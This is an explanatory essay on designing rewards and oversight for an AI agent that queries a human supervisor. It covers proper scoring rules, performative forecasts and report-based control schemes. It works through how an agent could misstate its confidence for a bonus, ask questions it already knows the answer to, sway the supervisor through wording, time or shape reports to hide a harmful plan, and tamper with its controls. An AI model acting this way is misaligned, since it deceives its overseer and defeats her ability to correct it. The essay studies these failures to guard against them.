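S(p, q) = Σᵢ qᵢ S(p, i)

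The rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, so that S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q), and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The distinction matters because, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes, many writers would call a rule proper even if it always gave the forecaster a score of 0. One well-known strictly proper rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Developers use the negative of this score as the error measure when training language models.

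Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that the supervisor will say yes to A. If it declares 99.9%, it expects to lose 0.01 bits. If it pretends to be only 70% sure, it expects to lose

0.999 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.001 × log₂(1/0.3) = 0.52 bits

so lying costs it about half a bit. Now suppose the designer also wants to encourage uncertain questions and pays one unit per bit of declared uncertainty. A forecast of 70% has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so the lie earns 0.88 − 0.52, or about 0.37 after rounding. Honesty earns 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. The agent does best by declaring about 78%, which earns 0.40.

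The penalty for inaccuracy therefore has to outweigh the payment. It needs about 1.7 times the payment's weight to make the 70% lie unprofitable. Smaller lies still benefit the agent, because slightly exaggerating doubt barely reduces accuracy. With ten times the weight, the agent's best report is 99.75% instead of 99.9%, which is close enough for most purposes.

But a penalty that large also gives the agent a reason to ask question A again. At ten times the weight, an honest agent expects to lose 0.1 by asking A, 7.9 by asking B and 9 by asking C. The scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for a given question, but the agent chooses which questions to ask, and it loses least on those whose answers it already knows.

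No scoring formula can both encourage honesty and give extra reward for doubt. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem that the expected score for honesty under a proper rule must be a convex function of the forecaster's beliefs. Someone who is honestly torn between "yes" and "no" therefore can't expect to score more than the average of what she would expect if she were sure of each.

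Declared forecasts are still useful as evidence. If the agent has declared 70% each time, an observer who sees a long run of approvals no longer needs an outside estimate of how often the supervisor would refuse. But an agent can forecast honestly and still be ignorant. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to predict events, distinguishes two gaps, one between what a model believes and what it reports, and another between what it has found out and what it could have found out. Proper scoring closes the first gap, however little the agent knows.

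Honesty can also fail if the forecast affects the answer. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. With their numbers, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove accurate once published. The commonly used quadratic scoring rule would give an average score of 0.82 for 10% or 90% but only 0.52 for 60%, so the AI can score higher by making events more predictable. A supervisor who reads "I am 90% sure you will agree" might be similarly swayed. The designer can hide the forecast until the supervisor has answered, but the agent can still influence her through the wording of the question.

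### Letting someone else choose the question

All these rewards leave the agent free to pick whichever question suits it best. Having an ecologist choose the topic stops the agent from asking an empty question. If the ecologist chooses the wetland, the agent has to ask B, and a binding "no" protects the wetland even though the agent's objective is as faulty as before.

Choosing what to ask about is difficult. Suppose each of ten natural features on the route is worth as much to the supervisor as the wetland, and she would refuse to lose three of them. If the agent picks one to ask about, it saves practically none. If she picks one at random, she has a 30% chance of saving it. A binding question about a feature raises its average value to her by 7.2 points, from 1 to 8.2, and takes 1 point's worth of her time. Asking about all ten would therefore leave her 62 points better off. But if the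 ten features are scattered among 1,000 entries about bolts and signs, a question about a random entry gains her 0.07 points on average and still takes 1 point's worth of her time.

A third party could use several models of the supervisor and ask her about whatever they disagree on most. Alignment researchers have studied a version of this in which a system answers 100,000 questions a day and a person can check only one. If the checker picks at random, there may be a million days with a serious mistake before the system has learned enough. If at least one in 1,000 of the candidate models is good, checking the most disputed question limits these days to 1,000. Nobody has shown how to get such a guarantee from a prediction system that doesn't keep an explicit list of candidates. The method also treats all mistakes as equally serious, so the supervisor could spend her day on a dispute over the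 colour of the signs.

### A report the agent doesn't write

The wording could also be taken out of the agent's hands, using a design from the discussion of Armstrong's ideas. In that design, a cautious agent may not carry out a doubtful plan until its supervisor lifts the ban. The agent can press a button that sends her a large report of raw data. She examines it with interpretability tools, which help show what is going on inside a model, and replies by editing the agent's motives. The agent's ordinary motives can affect when it presses the button, but not what the report contains. The proposal was aimed at leading questions, but it would also help against empty ones, since a full report on the road plan would include the wetland even if the agent would not have mentioned it.

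The agent still controls the timing, and it could press the button before it has picked a route, when the supervisor has nothing to object to. The designer can prevent this by having the report go out automatically once the plan is final and before any irreversible step. The agent also controls the plan, and it might search for a way to drain the wetland that seems unremarkable in the report. The sketch therefore gives the agent separate motives not to manipulate the supervisor and not to tamper with its own controls, which means the sketch depends on an agent that already shares some of her aims.

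It also depends on how carefully she reads the report. If she always notices the wetland, the report is worth 7.2 points to her on average. If she notices it only 13.6% of the time, the rate at which the testers refused dangerous commands, the report is worth 0.98, slightly too little to justify taking up time she values at one point. A data dump would probably also take her longer to read than a question about a wetland.

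Letting other people choose the agent's questions has another drawback. The agent may have surveyed the whole route and be the only one to know that otters breed under an old bridge. Neither the supervisor nor the ecologist would think to ask about otters, and they might miss the finding among thousands of others in the report. The designer can therefore let the agent add its own questions, without a bonus, to the ones that other people choose. An agent that shares the supervisor's aims will ask about the otters. The road-building agent will add no questions, but it will still have to obey her answer about the wetland.
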